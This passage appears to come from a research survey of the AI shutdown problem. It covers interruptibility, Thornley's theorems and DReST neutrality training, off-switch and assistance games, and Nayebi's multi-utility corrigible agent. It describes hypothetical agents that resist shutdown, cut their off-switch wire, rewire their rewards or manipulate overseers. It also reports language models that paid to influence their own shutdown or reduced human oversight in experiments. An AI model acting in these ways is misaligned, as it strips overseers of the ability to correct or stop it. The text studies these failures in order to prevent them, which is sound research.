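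Suppose the office robot can clean the corridor, which is worth 7, or enter the kitchen. Entering the kitchen earns no immediate reward, but the robot can then clean the floor, which is worth 10, or leave, which is worth 2. The cook makes it leave half the time. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of entering by adding the immediate reward to γ times the value of an action in the next state, where γ is 0.9 here. Q-learning uses the best action available there, so its estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so its estimate averages 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to stay in the corridor, where the cook doesn't interrupt it, while the Q-learning robot keeps entering the kitchen and lets the cook send it out.

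Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite MDPs, provided that the agent still tries every action in every state often enough. Interruptions can become almost certain to succeed, but only gradually, because an override that works every time from the start could prevent the agent from ever learning what lies beyond it. Sarsa has to be modified so that its estimate uses the action the agent's own policy would have chosen in the next state, instead of the one the person forced. This change restores the kitchen's value to 9.

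Interruptibility is a much weaker property than corrigibility. The proof depends on modelling an interruption as a change to the agent's action, not as an event in its environment. In the three-state model of the cleaning robot, pressing the switch moves the robot into the off state, so the interruption is part of the environment. After enough training runs in that model, a Q-learning agent would learn that cutting the wire is worth more than leaving it intact, and would cut it. Even where the theorem applies, an agent that learns nothing from interruptions has no reason to repair a broken switch. Nayebi adds that neither utility indifference nor interruptibility ensures that an agent is honest or that its successors will be obedient too.

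### Thornley's theorems

Instead of designing another agent, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked which properties lead an agent to interfere with its button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose that the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. These attempts cost nothing and change only the chance of a press. The main theorem has six conditions:

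- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
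- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances.** It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers to stay on will reliably try to stop the button being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to get it pressed. Because neither agent minds manipulating the button in itself, the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press, and each agent chooses the one most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers. The result doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, so it is more general than those of Soares and colleagues.

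The theorem does not rule out an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley shows that such a lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose such an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and always prefers more facts between runs of the same length. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run.

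An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with a button, but a patient agent may do it anyway. Say the fact-finder would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and is indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It would then also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A less patient agent would give up less to prevent shutdown, but it would also be less useful.

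To ensure that an agent leaves its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence. Training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would violate the indifference condition, but Thornley doubts that the result would be reliable. An agent penalised for blocking the button might learn only not to block it itself. A powerful agent could still mislead the person in charge, build a decoy button or recruit others to block the real one. The aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

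### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley chose to give up the completeness condition. Someone who can't decide between becoming a pilot and becoming a violinist may still be undecided after the orchestra offers another $100. This is a preferential gap. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra $100 would have made the person choose the orchestra. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) that end in shutdown after different lengths of time. The agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it can try to do its work well. The proposal is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

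Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that such an agent need not resist shutdown half of the time, because real choices are never simply between a short and a long trajectory. Allowing shutdown might mean a 99% chance of an early end and a 1% chance of a later one, with the chances reversed for resisting. A competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change its mind. So both options offer a chance of every length, and POST allows the agent to prefer one to the other.

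Thornley works out the agent's preferences by analogy with an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to pick your free flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't use resources to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality and proves that it follows from POST and conditions that competent agents should meet.

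Suppose the agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely.

| Shutdown comes after | Allow: chance | Allow: paperclips | Resist: chance | Resist: paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Two steps | 10% | 3 | 90% | 2 |
| Average | | 1.2 | | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown gets it one more paperclip whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time, and it has no preference between the two lengths. It allows shutdown even though its goal is useless to people, and the designers don't need to calculate a correction.

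The guarantee holds only if, for each way to resist shutdown, the agent has a way to allow shutdown that it likes at least as much at every length and more at some length. A neutral agent may resist when doing so has no drawback, and must resist when doing so helps with its task at every length. For example, a neutral robot that could do more work with the copper from its shutdown button's cable would pull the cable out, just as the indifferent robot did.

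### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent moves around a gridworld collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same gridworld many times and can't tell which attempt it is on. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

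λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before the power of λ is applied, and that power lowers the reward for repeating a length. With λ = 0.8 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run three times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.72 for another short run and by 1.40 for a long one.

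The agent can't alternate between short and long runs because it can't tell one attempt from another. If it chooses the short run with probability q each time, its first two attempts differ in length with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. Thornley and colleagues proved more generally that the best policies under this reward choose all lengths equally often and collect as much as possible at each length. They confirmed in small gridworlds that simple agents learn to do both.

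In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in the same way and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. Usefulness is the average share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between two lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for choosing each with equal probability. PPO and A2C are standard learning algorithms.

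| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A 79% to 21% split between the lengths would score about 0.74 for neutrality, so the DReST agents' choices were far from evenly split, but they did vary. Their higher usefulness surprised the researchers, since the ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those gridworlds too closely.

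They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task. In 100 further prompts, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced human oversight. The model trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. The reduction is large, but a neutral agent would never have used that influence, and a rate of 47% looks more like the random resistance that Thornley's argument was meant to exclude.

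A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests neutrality more directly on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, when the draft would score 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, which would lower the scores to 3 and 8 but raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral model would decline to do this. None of the training prompts involved chances, so the models had to generalise. The table shows the results for 500 prompts of this kind.

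| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 22.7% | 0.0% |

The training changed the models' likeliest answers almost completely. But if the models picked answers at random according to the probabilities they assigned, as chatbots often do, they would still accept a lower score to influence shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases. In further tests, influencing shutdown improved the score at both lengths, so a neutral agent should do it. Qwen favoured doing so, as the theory predicts, while Llama had come to avoid influencing shutdown in general. Llama's mistake is on the safe side, but it shows that the model had learned something other than neutrality. The models also only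 chose among written options. The researchers plan to test agents that carry out real computer tasks, where others have measured resistance to shutdown.

### Complying on request, and the cost of neutrality

Thorstad thinks Thornley's main theorem describes the wrong situation, because it covers only the preferences an agent has when nobody has made a request. A request can change those preferences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent that is unsure what people want can treat a request as evidence, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes has a further reason to comply. It isn't indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so after a request it no longer meets the condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

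This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only agents that meet its conditions. The dispute is about whether trained agents will care enough about people's wishes. Thornley expects any trained aversion to be unreliable. Thorstad answers that designers need to instil this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He argues that the difficulty of making agents that always do what we want doesn't show that they have this disposition.

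Thorstad also argues that neutrality reduces performance too much, and compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best at each length but overlooks that it could work for longer. Suppose a gridworld offers 2 coins in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral agent that chooses the length by tossing a coin averages 51. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because that score compares an agent only with what was possible at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by usefulness.

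Thornley had already answered a similar objection with an example. If a shady character offers to protect your car for $10, you would rather not have paid, whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Comparing paying with not paying separately for each outcome misleads you here because you prefer paying and keeping your windscreen to saving the $10 and losing it. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This answer defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad complains that people would often want the agent to have that preference.

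Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still be useful because, when outcomes are uncertain, it acts like an agent that maximises expected utility but is certain that it can't affect when it shuts down. It can still plan ahead. Suppose the office robot has a 90% chance of running for eight hours and a 10% chance of running for one. If it starts mopping at once, it cleans one room an hour, or 7.3 rooms on average. If it spends the first hour fetching a better mop, it cleans none in that hour but 14 by the end of the eight hours, or 12.6 on average, so it fetches the mop. It gives up work only where the purpose is to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, for example, the robot won't stop mopping to recharge unless its designers provide for that separately.

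Whether neutrality is worth this drawback depends on how likely an agent's goals are to go wrong, because Thornley intends it as a backstop for that case. An agent that cares about people may comply with shutdown without it. For an agent that doesn't, neutrality helps only if training can instil it more reliably than good goals. Thornley expects it can, because a run's length is easy to observe and reward accurately, and neutrality is simpler than human preferences. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

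## Deference through uncertainty about what people want

An indifferent or neutral agent leaves its off switch alone because it has nothing to gain by interfering. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley wanted to give an agent a positive reason to let people use the switch. Their agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person reaching for the switch as evidence that they don't want what it is about to do.

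### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game for two players, a human and a robot. It works like an MDP, except that both players act at every step and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

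With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning might adopt their reward function and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to increase the human's reward, and it uses the human's behaviour to work out how.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would probably conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person loses 0.04 but shows the robot that it should make 50 of each, worth 50. The robot can learn this even if it assumes that the person is making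 what they like best, because only somebody who valued the two items equally would then make one of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. The robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information, but large POMDPs are still very hard to solve.

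### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning proves a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

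Suppose the office robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. It is 70% confident that they are rubbish. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are, and −20 if somebody needs them. Acting at once therefore has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting is worth 7, because the person stops the robot only in the bad case. If lightning instead switched off a waiting robot 30% of the time, regardless of whether the papers were rubbish, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to act. The robot defers to the person only because the person's decision depends on U.

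But if the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, waiting is worth 7 × (1 − p) − 6 × p, or 7 − 13p. Waiting is better than acting only if p is below about 0.46, and this limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13p | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5p | 9.5% |
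| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1p | 2.0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × k − |μ| × c,

where k is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, the first term shrinks towards zero, while a person who makes mistakes keeps the second above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate people's utilities from their signals, as a machine-learning system would. There too, if people are imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

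Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool can make much better decisions than the toddler, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't simply keep a robot very uncertain about what people want, because that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

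### Misleading answers

Even a small chance of a misleading answer may be enough to stop an AI from deferring to a person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 on average if Alice's answer is always right, and 40.5 − 41ε if it is misleading with probability ε. Rob therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice's answer could mislead Rob because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

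At ε = 2%, Rob is still willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would ignore a refusal. Even if she refuses, there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. The theorem about free information assumes that Rob can do whatever seems best after hearing the answer. Deferring means doing what Alice says, so the theorem doesn't show that Rob should defer.

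If Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, ignoring Alice may be reasonable too. But the off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. Neth points out that designers now have to specify the right prior (the robot's initial probabilities), which is presumably just as hard. Russell imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident enough in the plan and thought people's answers might mislead it, it would go ahead without asking.

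The theorem about free information also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent has reason to doubt that it will always update this way. In Neth's view, strong assumptions lead to interesting guarantees for agents that may never be built, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but guarantee little.

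Neth argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect failures to defer to be rare, and that even a single failure could be catastrophic if its effects are irreversible.

### What happens when the agent has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human's decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which states MIRI's main objection to this approach, considers an AI that can also learn in other ways. Suppose someone reaches for the switch, and the AI concludes that its goal is wrong and that one of two others is right. It could achieve 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so guessing is worth 50. If it expects people to achieve 60 without it, shutting down is better than guessing. But it could achieve nearly 100 by resisting shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right,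 and then pursuing that goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act. Designers can't avoid this problem by making the AI believe that watching people is uninformative, because the AI defers only if it expects people's choices to reflect its true goal, and in that case watching them is informative.

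How dangerous this is depends on what the AI would value once it had learned everything it could. If it would value what people really want, people would no longer need the switch. But its conclusions depend on its rule for learning from people, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this rule must include assumptions about human error that no observation can check. According to Arbital, a sufficiently intelligent AI with a bad rule would foresee its eventual conclusions and resist shutdown from the start, as if it had been given a fixed bad goal.

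Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate about this between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that the AI would let people switch it off for the reasons in the original paper, because it starts with a weak prior and converges only gradually. That is a good answer while people's decisions are still the AI's best evidence, but it is less convincing for an AI that can postpone shutdown and learn another way.

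Russell also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning human values only moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is real progress compared with guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But nobody has such a rule, and an AI with a wrong one still has no reason to let people switch it off. The analogy also leaves out the hardest part, which is defining what people want. A proof that an algorithm finds square roots relies on an agreed definition of a square root, and nobody has a comparable definition for human values.

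### Errors that the robot doesn't know about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated what happens when the robot is uncertain about θ but has a mistake in its reward function. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

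In half of these cases, θ is 1 and people lose 50 from the risky action. This happens 5% of the time, so it lowers the expected value by 2.5. Because people can never gain more than 2, they lose on average whatever they do. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, since the faulty robot sees no reason to obey. Carey adds that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same failure.

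If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, people can order the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else. They gain 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, a faulty one will, and people again lose on average.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module whose code engineers can verify, rather than on the whole reward function and prior being right. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module. This requires less than correct uncertainty about everything that matters, but the incentive must hold even when the robot's other goals are wrong.

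### Private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is older or newer. All four combinations are equally likely. Running older code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running newer code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If the AI always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is 1.75. The user is perfectly rational and the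 AI wants only what the user wants, yet under the best policy the AI runs the code without asking half the time.

Garber and colleagues found a case where the AI asks less often when the user knows more, though one might expect it to ask more. The table gives the value of running each type of code on each of three equally likely versions.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
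| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, it is best for the AI always to ask and for the user to say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the user can see the full version number, it is best for the AI to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. The user can then infer from the question that the code is B, and refuses only on version 1.0. The average rises to 1.33, but the AI asks half as often.

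If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But when communication is limited, allowing one more possible message can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does. An AI that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer, which is worrying because people most want an off switch for AI that knows a great deal.

In all these games, bypassing the user increases the shared payoff. But Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, in which case an AI that bypasses people to increase the payoff may harm whatever the function leaves out. Nayebi starts from this version of the game to design a corrigible agent.

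### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person sees a blueprint of a house and builds it block by block. An AI assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

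An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network predicts the hidden blueprint and the person's next actions, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with a simulated person. To create it, they recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined that network with search so that the simulated person built houses about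 as quickly as real people do.

The table shows how the simulated person did with different assistants on houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Players were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

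This is what the theory of assistance games predicts, but the experiment had no off switch and didn't test whether the assistant would let somebody stop it. For the off-switch theorem to apply, the assistant's probabilities for the possible goals would have to be accurate. In the experiment, a network only approximated them, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant would also need to know how often people make mistakes, which it learned from a simulation based on five players. Finally, people would have to know what they want, and few know that in as much detail as a blueprint gives. Yudkowsky had already granted in the debate with Russell that researchers can train an AI to pursue a precise goal in an environment they fully understand, such as a grid of blocks, but he doubted that they could do the same for goals in the outside world.

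Exact solutions are also impractical to compute in most cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, but planning for the general case is still too slow to do while the robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that makes the best choice, so a robot that earns 63% of the best reward might not defer.

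A powerful AI would also have to serve many people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and that people may have a reason to mislead the robot about their preferences. The paper also explores how far this incentive weakens when people must show their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards.

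Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and little reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the real task. But the assistant would be uncertain only about the task, not about whether the judge's scores reflect what people want. An error in the judge could therefore have the same effect as Carey's programming error, and no objection from the user would correct it.

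## Ranking obedience above the task

An agent that defers to people because it is unsure of their wishes may stop deferring once it becomes confident, and a mistake in its reward function can make it confident from the start. Designers could instead make obedience a goal in its own right and rank it above the agent's task. The theorems about such agents assume less about the agent's beliefs but more about its training and its human supervisors.

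### Shutdown instructability

Obedience protects people only if they give the right orders. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. It could talk the user out of leaving, or respond to a shutdown request by opening a new chat window. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
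- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least 0 for the person, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt proved that the person's expected utility is then at least 0. The person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the person does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and under the caution condition, always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

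Suppose the office robot's next job is worth 6, 3 or −12 to the office, with equal probability, and switching it off is worth 0. If nobody can stop the robot, the average value is −1. If the robot is obedient and a vigilant person can tell which job it is about to do, they stop the harmful one and the average rises to 3. But suppose the robot has taken over the heating and the pipes will burst without it, so switching it off is worth −20. The vigilant person now never switches it off, and the average is −1 again. The robot is still obedient, but it has violated the caution condition by making itself indispensable.

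An agent could also decide for itself when to shut down. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the chatbot manipulates the user, works out what the user really values and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. It stops exactly when it should, but it would fail a user who simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent must be obedient and ensure that people are vigilant if it is never to leave them worse off than shutdown would, however their values change. The result covers changes in values that don't themselves make people less vigilant.

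Even a shutdown instructable agent can manipulate people. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating them into giving it more computing power, because they would still be better off letting it keep running.

Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, but they define vigilance and caution in terms of the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as keeping people vigilant by having AI advisers debate a plan, but their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

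### Five utilities instead of one

Nayebi wanted a guarantee of obedience that doesn't require knowing the person's utility function, and first proved a limit on what a single reward can do. The proof covers POMDPs in which shutting down earns 0 forever, a "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and some states are catastrophic for people but earn the agent a positive reward. No agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements for corrigibility in every such POMDP. It resists shutdown whenever it expects to earn more by continuing, and it rewires its reward if it can. If the office robot earns at most 1 a minute from ordinary work and 2.1 a minute after rewiring, then at γ = 0.9 rewiring is worth 21 and ordinary work at most 10. The agent also causes a catastrophe if that is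 the only way to reach a large reward.

Nayebi's agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send the person messages. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities.

| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 7 |
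| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 for no impact, otherwise down to −1, using a version of AUP | 5 |
| Task | between −B and B | 1 |

The weights, α₁ to α₅, must decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min|

Here c_min is the mildest nonzero low-impact score. If B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights satisfy all three conditions: 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. These conditions ensure that the worst result of a safe choice scores higher than the best result of an unsafe one.

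| Safe choice | Lowest score | Unsafe choice | Highest score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 | Act at once | −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 | 1 |
| Wait and tell the truth | 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 | Wait and lie | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Wait, tell the truth, no impact | 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 | Wait, tell the truth, some impact | 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises the sum therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids impact, and pursues its task only within those limits. This is Nayebi's single-step theorem. The weight on switch access doesn't appear in the conditions because waiting never damages the switch in this model.

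A weighted sum is still a single reward, so an agent that could rewire it would have the same reason to do so. Nayebi's later theorems avoid this problem by capping the reward at every step, which rules out the kind of rewiring used in the no-go result. In a 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi also proposes penalising the agent for changes to its own utilities.

### How much error the theorem allows

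A real agent would have to learn the five utilities, and would learn them imperfectly. Let the model error be the largest difference between the learned sum and the true one in any possible history. Let the planning error be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy. Nayebi proved that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or having an impact) is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

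where C adds up the reciprocals of the three margins. In the example, C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. Each failure costs the agent at least the corresponding margin, so an agent that loses little overall can't fail often. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

An error of 0.01 is very small for a sum that ranges from −29 to 17, but it still allows a failure in about one decision in six. With errors of 0.0625 each, the bound reaches 100% and rules out nothing.

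The bound is looser than it needs to be. Nayebi measures the planning error against the true sum, so a planning error of 0.01 limits failures to 3.2% whatever the model error. But this makes the assumption about planning very strong. Checking it requires knowing how well the agent does on the true utilities, but the agent has only the learned ones.

### Guarantees over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly might disobey now to get more reward later. To rule this out, Nayebi's multi-step theorem requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), the largest difference that an action could make to the total discounted reward from later steps. M is the largest possible size of the reward at one step, which is 29 in the example. The smallest margin is 0.5, so the discount factor γ must be below about 0.0085. A reward one step later is then worth less than 1% of the same reward now, which makes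 the agent useless for any task that requires planning.

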